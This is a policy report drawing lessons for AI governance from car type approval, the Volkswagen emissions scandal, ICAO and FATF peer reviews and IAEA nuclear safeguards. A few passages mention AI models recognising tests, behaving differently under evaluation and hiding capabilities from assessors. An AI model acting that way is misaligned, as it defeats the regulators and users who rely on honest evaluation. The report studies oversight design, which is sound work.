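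The American car industry has the opposite complaint, that the rules are too vague for companies to certify themselves. Its trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported adoption but objected that nobody can yet measure the human standard. It also called the rule that a system "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, and doubted that outside testers could assess a system across the full range of complex situations. The last point is fair, but it also applies to some extent to manufacturers. An outside assessor can at least look for situations the manufacturer left out of its safety case.

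Assessors will need new skills for this, because someone who measures stopping distances well may never have audited a company or examined a simulation. The forum was already discussing what should qualify a technical service to audit manufacturers under the 2020 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Revision 3 to the 1958 Agreement*. Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities, but a British official explained in January 2026 that they apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to authorities that receive it.

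### The diesel emissions scandal

Type approval failed badly to control diesel emissions, even though the standard was a clear numerical limit. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that detected laboratory tests. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where some models in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

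European assessors had measured the cars correctly, but always in much the same way, at set speeds on rollers. EU law had prohibited this kind of software since 2007. A European Parliament inquiry found that no EU authority had searched for it before the scandal, although officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory.

Researchers at West Virginia University made the discovery possible by putting portable equipment in ordinary cars and driving them on American roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagens far above the limit, and American regulators then pressed the company for an explanation. The United States relies on self-certification, so its system succeeded here mainly because outsiders tested cars already on sale and the government could impose large penalties. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to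 pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

The European system also gave assessors an incentive to be lenient. A manufacturer could apply to the authority of any EU country for an approval that was valid in all of them. The manufacturer also chose and paid the technical service. An authority or technical service that asked difficult questions risked losing the work to a less demanding one.

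Other countries also could not easily correct a bad approval decision. In 2016 German officials reported that some Fiat cars reduced their emissions controls after 22 minutes, when the standard test took about 20. Fiat denied cheating, and the Italian authority that had approved the cars defended them. Germany had to take its complaint to the European Commission, which tried to mediate and opened legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017.

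The EU added on-road emissions tests for new types of car in 2017. The following year it passed a stricter law on vehicle approval, which has applied since September 2020. Each country must now check at least one car for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. A country can also act against a faulty car without waiting for the authority that approved it. The law brings UN vehicle regulations into the EU's approval system (European Commission, 2025), so these checks can also find cars that were approved under a UN Regulation but don't meet it in practice.

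In February 2016 Germany opposed new provisions on technical services in the draft revision of the UN agreement because they would conflict with the stricter rules the European Commission had just proposed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to the draft text of Revision 3* (2016). The revised agreement did include common requirements for assessing and designating technical services. But manufacturers can still choose which authority to apply to, so they still have an incentive to look for a lenient one.

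### Approving an AI system or a model

A carmaker can limit its system to certain roads, speeds and weather, and an assessor can concentrate on those. A hospital could similarly limit a chatbot to, for example, questions about 200 common medicines in two languages, and have it pass anything else to a pharmacist. An authority could then ask for a safety case and test whether the chatbot stays within its limits. A competent and careful pharmacist would be a reasonable benchmark for its performance.

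The general-purpose model behind the chatbot has no such limits. Its developer could still write a safety case for a particular danger, arguing, for example, that the model will not give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. The evidence might include expert tests, attempts to break the safeguards and a plan for monitoring use. Governments could therefore approve finished systems for particular uses and assess models one danger at a time. Approval of a model would cover only the dangers assessed. It would also be hard to find a human benchmark for an agent that can attack a thousand networks at once.

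The rule on software updates would also need to change. A carmaker can often show that an update to the navigation screen does not affect the brakes. Retraining a model can change many of its abilities at once, and the developer may not know which ones until it has tested them. It would be safer to assume that retraining affects the approval unless repeating some of the tests, as suggested above for shared test data, shows otherwise.

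Full mutual recognition would also let developers seek approval from the most lenient authority. Suppose 20 countries can approve AI models, and each has an independent 10% chance of being too lenient about a given danger. The chance that at least one is too lenient is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A developer that knew which country was too lenient could apply there, and the other 19 would have to accept the approval. Countries could limit the damage by accepting each other's test data but making their own approval decisions, as they do for chemicals.

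If governments did want to recognise approvals, they would need checks like those the EU added after the diesel scandal. These could be cheaper for AI than for cars. A regulator could open an ordinary account with a developer and question the same model that customers use, without identifying itself. Its questions would have to look like normal use, since models can sometimes recognise a test. Penalties for cheating would deter AI developers less than carmakers, because a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat the tests, so prosecutors could punish the company.

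The forum's most attractive feature for AI is probably its membership, which includes both the United States and China. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, but four months later it voted for UN rules on automated driving. It gave up very little, because the 1998 agreement requires consensus and leaves each country to write its own law. China led the drafting of the rules' core contents, according to Xinhua. A similar pair of agreements on AI could let both countries help write the assessment methods, while a smaller group of countries accepted one another's results.

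Such talks would need to move faster than the talks on cars did. The forum's working group started on the texts in 2019, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a second phase of amendments that runs until January 2029. The forum could also build on decades of shared regulations and on existing approval authorities.

Trade could give American developers a reason to cooperate even without a federal rule. An American carmaker that wants to sell a self-driving car in Europe will need approval from a European authority, even if US law doesn't require approval. Although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation defends self-certification, it has suggested that the American regulator could assess some systems itself, in the hope that other countries would reciprocate.

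## Reviews of national regulators in aviation and money laundering

Before the diesel scandal, EU countries had to accept vehicle approvals from one another's authorities, and nobody regularly checked whether those authorities were strict enough. In aviation and finance, international bodies review the national authorities. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has its offices at the OECD, reviews how well countries fight money laundering. Neither body can fine a state, but a state with a poor result can lose money because of how foreign governments and banks respond.

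### Standards under the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a state to recognise the certificates that another state issues for its aircraft and crew, as long as the rules for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A Kenyan airliner can therefore land in Paris without a French inspector first certifying it as airworthy.

ICAO has 193 member states, which elect 36 of them to its Council. The Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. For example, if a standard requires pilots to have a medical examination every year, a country can keep a rule that requires one only every two years, but other countries can then refuse to let its pilots fly in their airspace.

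This flexibility makes it easier for 193 states to agree on standards. But a state may not report its differences honestly, or may have good laws that nobody enforces. In 1999 ICAO began a programme of regular audits to check for both problems.

### How ICAO scores a state

Auditors in the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme look for eight "critical elements" of a national safety system:

1. an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records
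2. detailed regulations that put ICAO's standards into effect
3. an aviation authority with enough staff and money
4. minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff
5. guidance and equipment for inspectors
6. checks on airlines, pilots and others before they receive a licence or certificate
7. continued inspections afterwards, known as surveillance
8. a process for resolving safety problems, with penalties if necessary

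The auditors work through a standard set of protocol questions. Each question concerns one critical element and one area, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. If the auditors cannot find enough evidence that the state complies, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A state with 600 applicable questions and 180 findings would score 70%, and resolving 60 of those findings would raise it to 80%. ICAO can often confirm from its headquarters that a state has passed a new law, but it has to send a team to confirm that inspectors have changed how they work.

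Every question counts equally, so the score does not distinguish a missing training record from an airline that should not be flying. ICAO issues a separate warning for the worst cases, a "significant safety concern", when a state lets an airline or other operator keep its licence without meeting the minimum requirements, which puts international flights at immediate risk. ICAO publishes states' scores in *Safety Audit Results*, where it cautions that such a concern does not necessarily mean a particular airline is at fault.

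The average score was 68.67% for 2022 to 2024 and 69.8% in 2025, according to the news site Aviación al Día. In the earlier period, states scored lowest on resolving safety problems (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%) and qualified staff (63.21%). States seem to find it easier to pass aviation laws than to hire good inspectors and act on their findings.

A state can raise its score quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. South Africa's preliminary score that month was 95.12%, which Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher report was the eighth highest in the world. New Zealand scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit, lower than in its previous one, although the auditors found no significant safety issues, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026). The score measures how well a regulator meets ICAO's requirements, so these results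 do not show that Nigerian airlines are safer than New Zealand's. A small regulator might supervise its airlines well without having every procedure the auditors ask for.

Scores can also be out of date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities and seven postponements for 2025, compared with ten in the previous three years combined. ICAO's auditors identified 2,862 problems that year and closed 985. The official who now oversees the programme sees a clear need to consider time limits on old results. ICAO has also trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a safety process exists only formally or makes a difference in practice.

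### American ratings of foreign regulators

ICAO cannot stop an airline from flying, but the United States can keep foreign airlines out of its market. Before the US transport department grants a foreign airline a permit, it asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether the airline's home regulator is capable of certifying and supervising it. The FAA normally sends a team to the country, and it judges the regulator by ICAO's standards.

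The FAA then puts the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country can fly to the United States and sell seats jointly with American airlines without limit (FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024)). A Category 2 country either lacks the necessary laws or has a regulator that falls short in areas such as expertise, record keeping or inspections. Its airlines can keep their existing US flights but cannot add any. Israel's airlines faced these limits until the country regained Category 1, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) puts China in Category 1, and Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

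A poor rating affects every airline from the country, including the well-run ones. This is unfair to them, but it gives them a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator. The ratings work because so many airlines want to fly to the United States, and a rating from Barbados would have far less effect. They also work because the FAA applies standards that the rated countries have accepted as members of ICAO, so those countries cannot easily dismiss a poor rating as protectionism.

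### Oversight scores and accidents

Strong oversight helps prevent accidents, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. This is very plausible, but recent accident figures are weak evidence for it. As the average oversight score rose in 2025, the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one Air India crash killed 260 people. One year's figures depend heavily on luck, and aircraft, training and many other things change along with oversight.

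Accidents are also too rare to reveal much about most regulators. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which counts accidents differently from ICAO, recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about every 50 years. If poor regulation doubled the risk, the country would still have one only about every 25 years. Auditors therefore have to look at inspections, staff and enforcement.

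The evidence about audits of individual airlines is better. Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to the travel site intravelreport (2026). Part of the difference may arise because safer airlines are more likely to seek the audit. The comparison also provides little evidence about ICAO's programme, which examines regulators.

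### How FATF reviews a country

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries. FATF is separate from the OECD and has 40 members, including the United States and China, though it has suspended Russia. Its 40 Recommendations, which are not a treaty, set out what countries should do to stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. For example, banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and the authorities should be able to find out who really owns a company.

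FATF checks compliance through peer review, which it calls mutual evaluation. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the steps. Preparations begin at least six months before a team visits the country. The team, about five experts including specialists in law, finance and policing, spends around ten working days there. Over the next 27 weeks or more, the team drafts its report, outside reviewers comment on it, and the country can dispute the ratings. FATF's members debate the report at one of their three annual meetings and decide its final wording.

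The country receives two sets of ratings. The first grades its laws and institutions on each of the 40 Recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The second grades its results on each of 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low", such as whether it convicts money launderers and confiscates their profits. A country might earn a good grade in the first set for requiring companies to register their real owners, but a poor grade in the second because the register is full of false names and the police never consult it.

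Most countries belong to one of nine regional bodies rather than to FATF itself, and these bodies review them against the same Recommendations. Altogether, more than 200 countries and territories take part.

A country that does poorly in a review can be put on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline, and they leave the list after a visit confirms the fixes. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June, none of them a FATF member in its own right. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's Reuters report, *FATF removes Bulgaria,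 Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

The "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks check business with Myanmar more thoroughly.

Governments give the lists legal force through their own laws in different ways. The European Commission considers the grey list when drawing up its own list of high-risk countries, to which it added Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). European banks must make extra checks on transactions involving countries on the Commission's list. That list covers only countries outside the EU, so it never included Bulgaria. British law is now more lenient. Since 30 June 2026 it has automatically required extra checks only for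 black-listed countries, although banks must still make them wherever they judge the risk high, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026).

### What grey-listing costs a country

A country on the grey list can lose foreign business and investment, even though the list does not forbid anyone to do business with it. Foreign banks may decide that the extra checks are not worth the trouble, and investors may treat the listing as a warning.

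The cost of grey-listing is hard to measure because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which might put off investors anyway, and a listing may coincide with a global downturn. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate these effects in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. They started with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select those that helped to predict either capital flows or listing.

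After allowing for these variables, they found that grey-listing reduced inflows of foreign capital by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. This estimate covers three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. With only one quarter on each side, the estimate falls to 4.8% of GDP.

Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. They studied 86 countries, including 45 that FATF had grey-listed, with most of the data from 2005 to 2022. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden change when FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, possibly because banks are slow to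 rebuild relationships they have ended.

The newer study implies a loss of $130 million to $260 million for a country that produces $10 billion of goods and services a quarter, while the older one implies a loss of $760 million. The newer estimate is probably better, because it draws on more listed countries and two different methods gave similar results. Several earlier studies found little or no effect, but one based on records of international bank messages found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments.

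None of these studies shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui measured only formal channels, and note that some of the missing money may have moved through informal transfer networks or cryptocurrencies, which are harder for authorities to trace.

### Criticisms of FATF and its reforms

One common complaint is that countries pass laws to satisfy FATF and then do little with them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. Partly to prevent this, FATF rates results separately from laws, and its latest round of reviews gives results more weight. According to FATF (2026), each country now also receives a list of the most important improvements to complete within three years. But results are harder to judge fairly than laws. Whether ten convictions a year is a good result depends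 on how much money laundering a country has, and nobody knows that amount.

The system also does the most harm to poor countries. They may have to spend scarce money on financial investigators while losing foreign capital, and some research has linked grey-listing to reductions in aid. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and gave the least developed countries two years instead of one to improve before it considers listing them. The change in British law should also help these countries, though it makes the grey list less of a threat.

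Charities have suffered because banks sometimes refuse to send money to places where terrorist groups operate, even for food or medicine. In June 2026 FATF amended its Recommendation on terrorism sanctions so that the sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. According to *International cooperation*, a notice from Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, FATF also asks that checks on Myanmar not disrupt aid, legitimate charities or the money that migrants send home. A bank may still decide that a small charity's account is not worth the risk.

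FATF's 40 members write rules for more than 200 jurisdictions, and they can list a country that had no part in the decision. FATF has begun to invite some non-members to its meetings as guests, currently Jamaica and Nigeria. In June 2026 it launched a strategy group with the heads of the regional bodies and admitted an association of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies as an observer. Non-members can now argue their case more easily, but the strategy group is only advisory and the members still decide.

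### Peer review of AI oversight

Governments could review one another's oversight of AI developers in a similar way. Reviewers would examine regulators, not models, so their work would complement the shared test data and approvals discussed earlier.

| Question | Aviation | Money laundering | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | ICAO's Council of 36 states | FATF's members | All participating states, whether or not they host developers |
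| Who does the assessing? | ICAO's auditors, some on loan from member states | Experts from other countries | Experts from other countries, including technical staff from the government institutes |
| Who checks the assessors? | ICAO trains them and sets the questions | Outside reviewers and the members check each report | A small secretariat compares reports for consistency |
| Who must accept the result? | States must recognise certificates if the rules behind them meet ICAO's standards | Each government decides what force to give the lists | Each state decides how far to rely on a well-rated regulator |
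| What follows failure? | A low published score, and possibly limits on the country's airlines | Public listing and extra checks by banks | A published plan for improvement, and extra tests of the country's models abroad |

The reviewers could borrow FATF's two sets of ratings. They would rate the law by asking whether developers must have outsiders evaluate their models, whether they must report serious incidents, and whether the regulator can demand documents and stop a release. They would rate results by sampling cases and checking what the regulator did. Suppose developers reported 40 serious incidents in a year, and the reviewers picked ten at random and found that the regulator never followed up on six. The country would receive a good grade for its reporting law and a poor one for acting on the reports.

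Such a review could find weaknesses that no test of a model would reveal. The regulator might have three engineers to supervise eight developers, or its senior officials might often leave to work for those developers. It might also lack the power to act on its findings, like almost all the testing bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined. Aviation has a similar problem. In ICAO's audits, states score worst on resolving the safety issues they have identified.

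In the United States, reviewers would have to look at the states as well as the federal government, because state laws create the duties to report incidents and hire auditors.

Confidentiality would be a problem, because a government may not want foreign officials to read test results for its companies' unreleased models. The regulator could remove technical details from the files, or let reviewers read the files only on its own premises. If it removed details, the reviewers would have to trust that it had not also removed evidence of its own mistakes.

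### Reviewing the few states that host developers

FATF's members all have banks, so each can provide experienced reviewers and expects other countries to review it in turn, which gives it some reason to be fair. Few countries have supervised a developer of leading AI models. Kenyan experts helping to review the United States would have little experience to draw on, and American experts reviewing Kenya would find few developers to ask about. China would have the necessary experience, but the US government would be unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect its regulators' files. If an AI review body approved reports by consensus, as FATF does, the United States or China could also block criticism of itself.

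An average score would also be misleading, because the United States and China developed 88.7% of the notable AI models of 2024. Suppose 50 states take part, and those two each score 40% while the other 48 each score 90%. The simple average is 88%, but weighting each country's score by its share of models lowers it to about 46%.

The greatest difficulty is that listing works best against countries that depend on others. Grey-listed countries need access to foreign banks, but in AI most of the world needs access to American and Chinese models. FATF has never put the United States on the grey list, although a 2016 review criticised the country for making it too easy to hide who owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the government exempted American companies from it.

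A large market could create more pressure by copying the FAA. The EU, for example, could accept some test results from countries whose regulators had good ratings and require its own full assessment of models from all other countries. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice the $1 million fee from the earlier example, but it might well lobby its own government for a stronger regulator to avoid a six-week delay to every release. Some proposals would have an international AI body certify whole jurisdictions.

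Peer reviewers would still miss dangers that the regulator had missed. They would read files and interview officials without testing a model, whereas nuclear inspectors measure material on site. They might give a high rating to a regulator that followed every procedure but relied on a test that failed to detect a model's hacking abilities. Reviews of AI regulators would also need to be much faster than FATF's, whose current round will take nearly six years. Regulators could file evidence online between visits, as states do for ICAO, but the reviewing body would need staff to read it.

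Reviewers would need different questions for the many states without a leading developer. ICAO already leaves out protocol questions that do not apply to a state. In Barbados, reviewers could ask whether the health ministry sees any test results before a hospital starts using a chatbot, whether anyone collects reports of harm, and whether the government could have a dangerous system switched off. Officials from Jamaica or Kenya would be well qualified to ask these questions because their governments face the same problems.

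## Nuclear safeguards and how far the comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which joined the UN system in 1957, checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Unlike the teams that review aviation and banking supervisors, its inspectors weigh uranium, count fuel assemblies and take samples for laboratory tests. Since 2023, company leaders, academics and the UN Secretary-General have suggested a similar agency for AI. Critics mostly reply that nobody can count AI models the way inspectors count uranium.

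### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each facility is laid out. Facilities record what comes in and goes out, and regularly count their stock. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports and measure some of the material themselves. Between visits, cameras film the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

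The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 900 kg and finds 495 kg at the end. Five kilograms are missing, perhaps because of measurement errors or dust in the pipes. To judge how much this matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reproduces the IAEA's figures:

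| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Other uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

If the missing 5 kg were power-station fuel with 5% uranium-235, it would be only 1/300 of a significant quantity, whereas 5 kg of plutonium would be more than half of one. Significant quantities allow for losses in processing, so a smaller amount is not necessarily safe. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which is less than one significant quantity.

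Inspectors also need to detect a diversion in time. The IAEA aims to detect one within about a month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these targets roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had secretly prepared everything else.

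Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, its accounts could be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors must therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

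The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all their nuclear material, but for two decades inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

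In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in response. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium.

By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. In its conclusions for 2024, which Energy Jobline (2025) republished, the agency could vouch only for declared material in 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. In 61 others, it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

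An AI agency could easily repeat the mistake of early nuclear safeguards by testing only the models that developers submitted. It would then learn nothing about a more capable model that a company was using internally.

### Why states let inspectors in

States accepted safeguards as part of a bargain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The sharing has been fairly broad. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of governments that works on the treaty, counts 146 IAEA members that have taken part in the agency's technical cooperation, including 35 of the least developed countries.

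The treaty also exempts the most powerful states, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, from having to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some facilities, but the IAEA inspects only some of these, and the states can withdraw material from its oversight, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular facilities and items.

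Exporters put commercial pressure on states to accept safeguards. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any state other than the nuclear powers unless it accepts comprehensive safeguards, though they made an exception for India in 2008.

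### North Korea and Iran

North Korea shows that inspectors can find evidence of a violation but have little power to stop it. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, expelled them in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, under an agreement among six countries, to monitor the shutdown of the Yongbyon nuclear complex, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return among the agency's aims.

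Attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 led to a complete suspension of inspections in the country, according to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA (2025)). Iran also passed a law that put conditions on its cooperation. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but Grossi told the Board that they still lacked full access (IAEA (2025)). More military strikes followed in 2026, and that June Grossi reported that the conflict had harmed the safeguards system itself (IAEA (2026)).

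The IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce its findings on its own, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Its Board can refer a state to the Security Council, but the five countries that the NPT exempts can each veto action there.

### Who wants an IAEA for AI

Three OpenAI leaders made the best-known proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt these measures voluntarily at first, and governments could then make them compulsory in their own countries. Less capable models would stay outside the system.

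Belfield (2025) gives the fullest version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The proposed agency would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would monitor companies and computing sites directly, whereas a body modelled on ICAO or FATF would certify whole jurisdictions. It could start by comparing companies' published policies with outside assessors' findings, and begin inspecting data centres later. The IAEA also started small, with rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

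Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the call at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was proposing something milder, a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give technology to countries and companies that followed the rules, with the IAEA as one of several models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the design because a large developer can meet expensive rules more easily than a small rival. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council in September that standards should not lock in incumbents.

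Grossi, who heads the IAEA, is sceptical of an equivalent for AI. In a July 2026 interview with RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, he doubted that anyone could govern what was happening in Russia, China and the United States as if it were one thing. He preferred setting some common criteria and working directly with leading companies to get minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian nuclear company.

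Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that most discussions of an IAEA for AI stress its limits: software is hard to monitor, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies lead the work, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will supply evidence on what remains in dispute.

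### Counting chips instead of models

Checking stock against records can reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium, but it cannot protect model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Once a developer has published the weights, guarding them no longer serves a purpose.

Belfield proposes monitoring training, which needs huge sites, a great deal of electricity and specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could keep a register of chips and send coded queries to a random selection to check whether anyone was using them for an undeclared project. Early research suggests that patterns of electricity use can help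 distinguish training from other computing, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. Hatz also cites Baker, who argues that focusing on chips could make AI about as verifiable as nuclear arms control has been.

Governments could treat 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, as AI's significant quantity. A developer whose chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach it. A site that size is hard to hide. But if better methods cut the computing needed for the same abilities to a tenth, 2,900 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Belfield accepts that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are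 not radioactive.

Counting chips could still serve the narrow purpose of detecting very large models that a company or country has trained but not declared. An assessor could then ask to see them.

### Judging what a model does

Even a perfect count would not show whether the model was dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. It also argues that anyone verifying capabilities must be at least as capable as the people under inspection, which is not required of an inspector of physical material.

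That objection seems too strong. An assessor can see that an agent broke into a test server without being able to do so themselves. But the objection holds for a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do, a problem that inspectors don't face when they weigh plutonium.

An agency could avoid part of this problem by verifying the developer's process, much as inspectors do at chemical laboratories. It could then conclude only that the developer had done what it promised, not that the model was safe.

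### Trade secrets and spying

Inspectors at an AI company might see its training methods, unreleased models and security flaws. The IAEA has long dealt with similar concerns about confidentiality. Its rules forbid it from passing on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with limited exceptions, according to the safeguards text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Staff may see details only if their duties require it. States can also reject individual inspectors and, under the Additional Protocol, shield commercially sensitive equipment from view.

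These rules would help, but a leak could do more damage in AI. A state that steals a centrifuge design still needs years to build a plant, while a company with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. Developers would probably insist that inspectors work on their premises and take no copies away.

The Lowy Institute suggests using verifiers from countries without leading AI developers, such as Australia, because they have no companies to favour and little use for a developer's methods. It accepts that China would not see Australia, a close American ally, as neutral. A team of mixed nationality might be more acceptable, although its members would first have to learn how to examine AI models.

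Strict confidentiality rules like the IAEA's would also leave other countries with less information. Country C in the earlier example might learn only that a developer had complied, not how the model behaved in C's language.

### A bargain that leaves out the leaders

The NPT's exemptions would not work for AI, because a system that exempted the United States and China would miss most of the leading models. The IAEA can exempt the nuclear powers because its main job is to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI agency would mainly have to assess products that the leading states already make and sell.

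The rest of the bargain is easier to copy. Belfield proposes letting only countries that meet the agency's standards import advanced chips, and Altman's forum would similarly offer access to technology. This would give a country with no chip industry a good reason to accept inspectors. The United States would gain much less because its companies design the leading chips, and China could respond by relying on its own chips.

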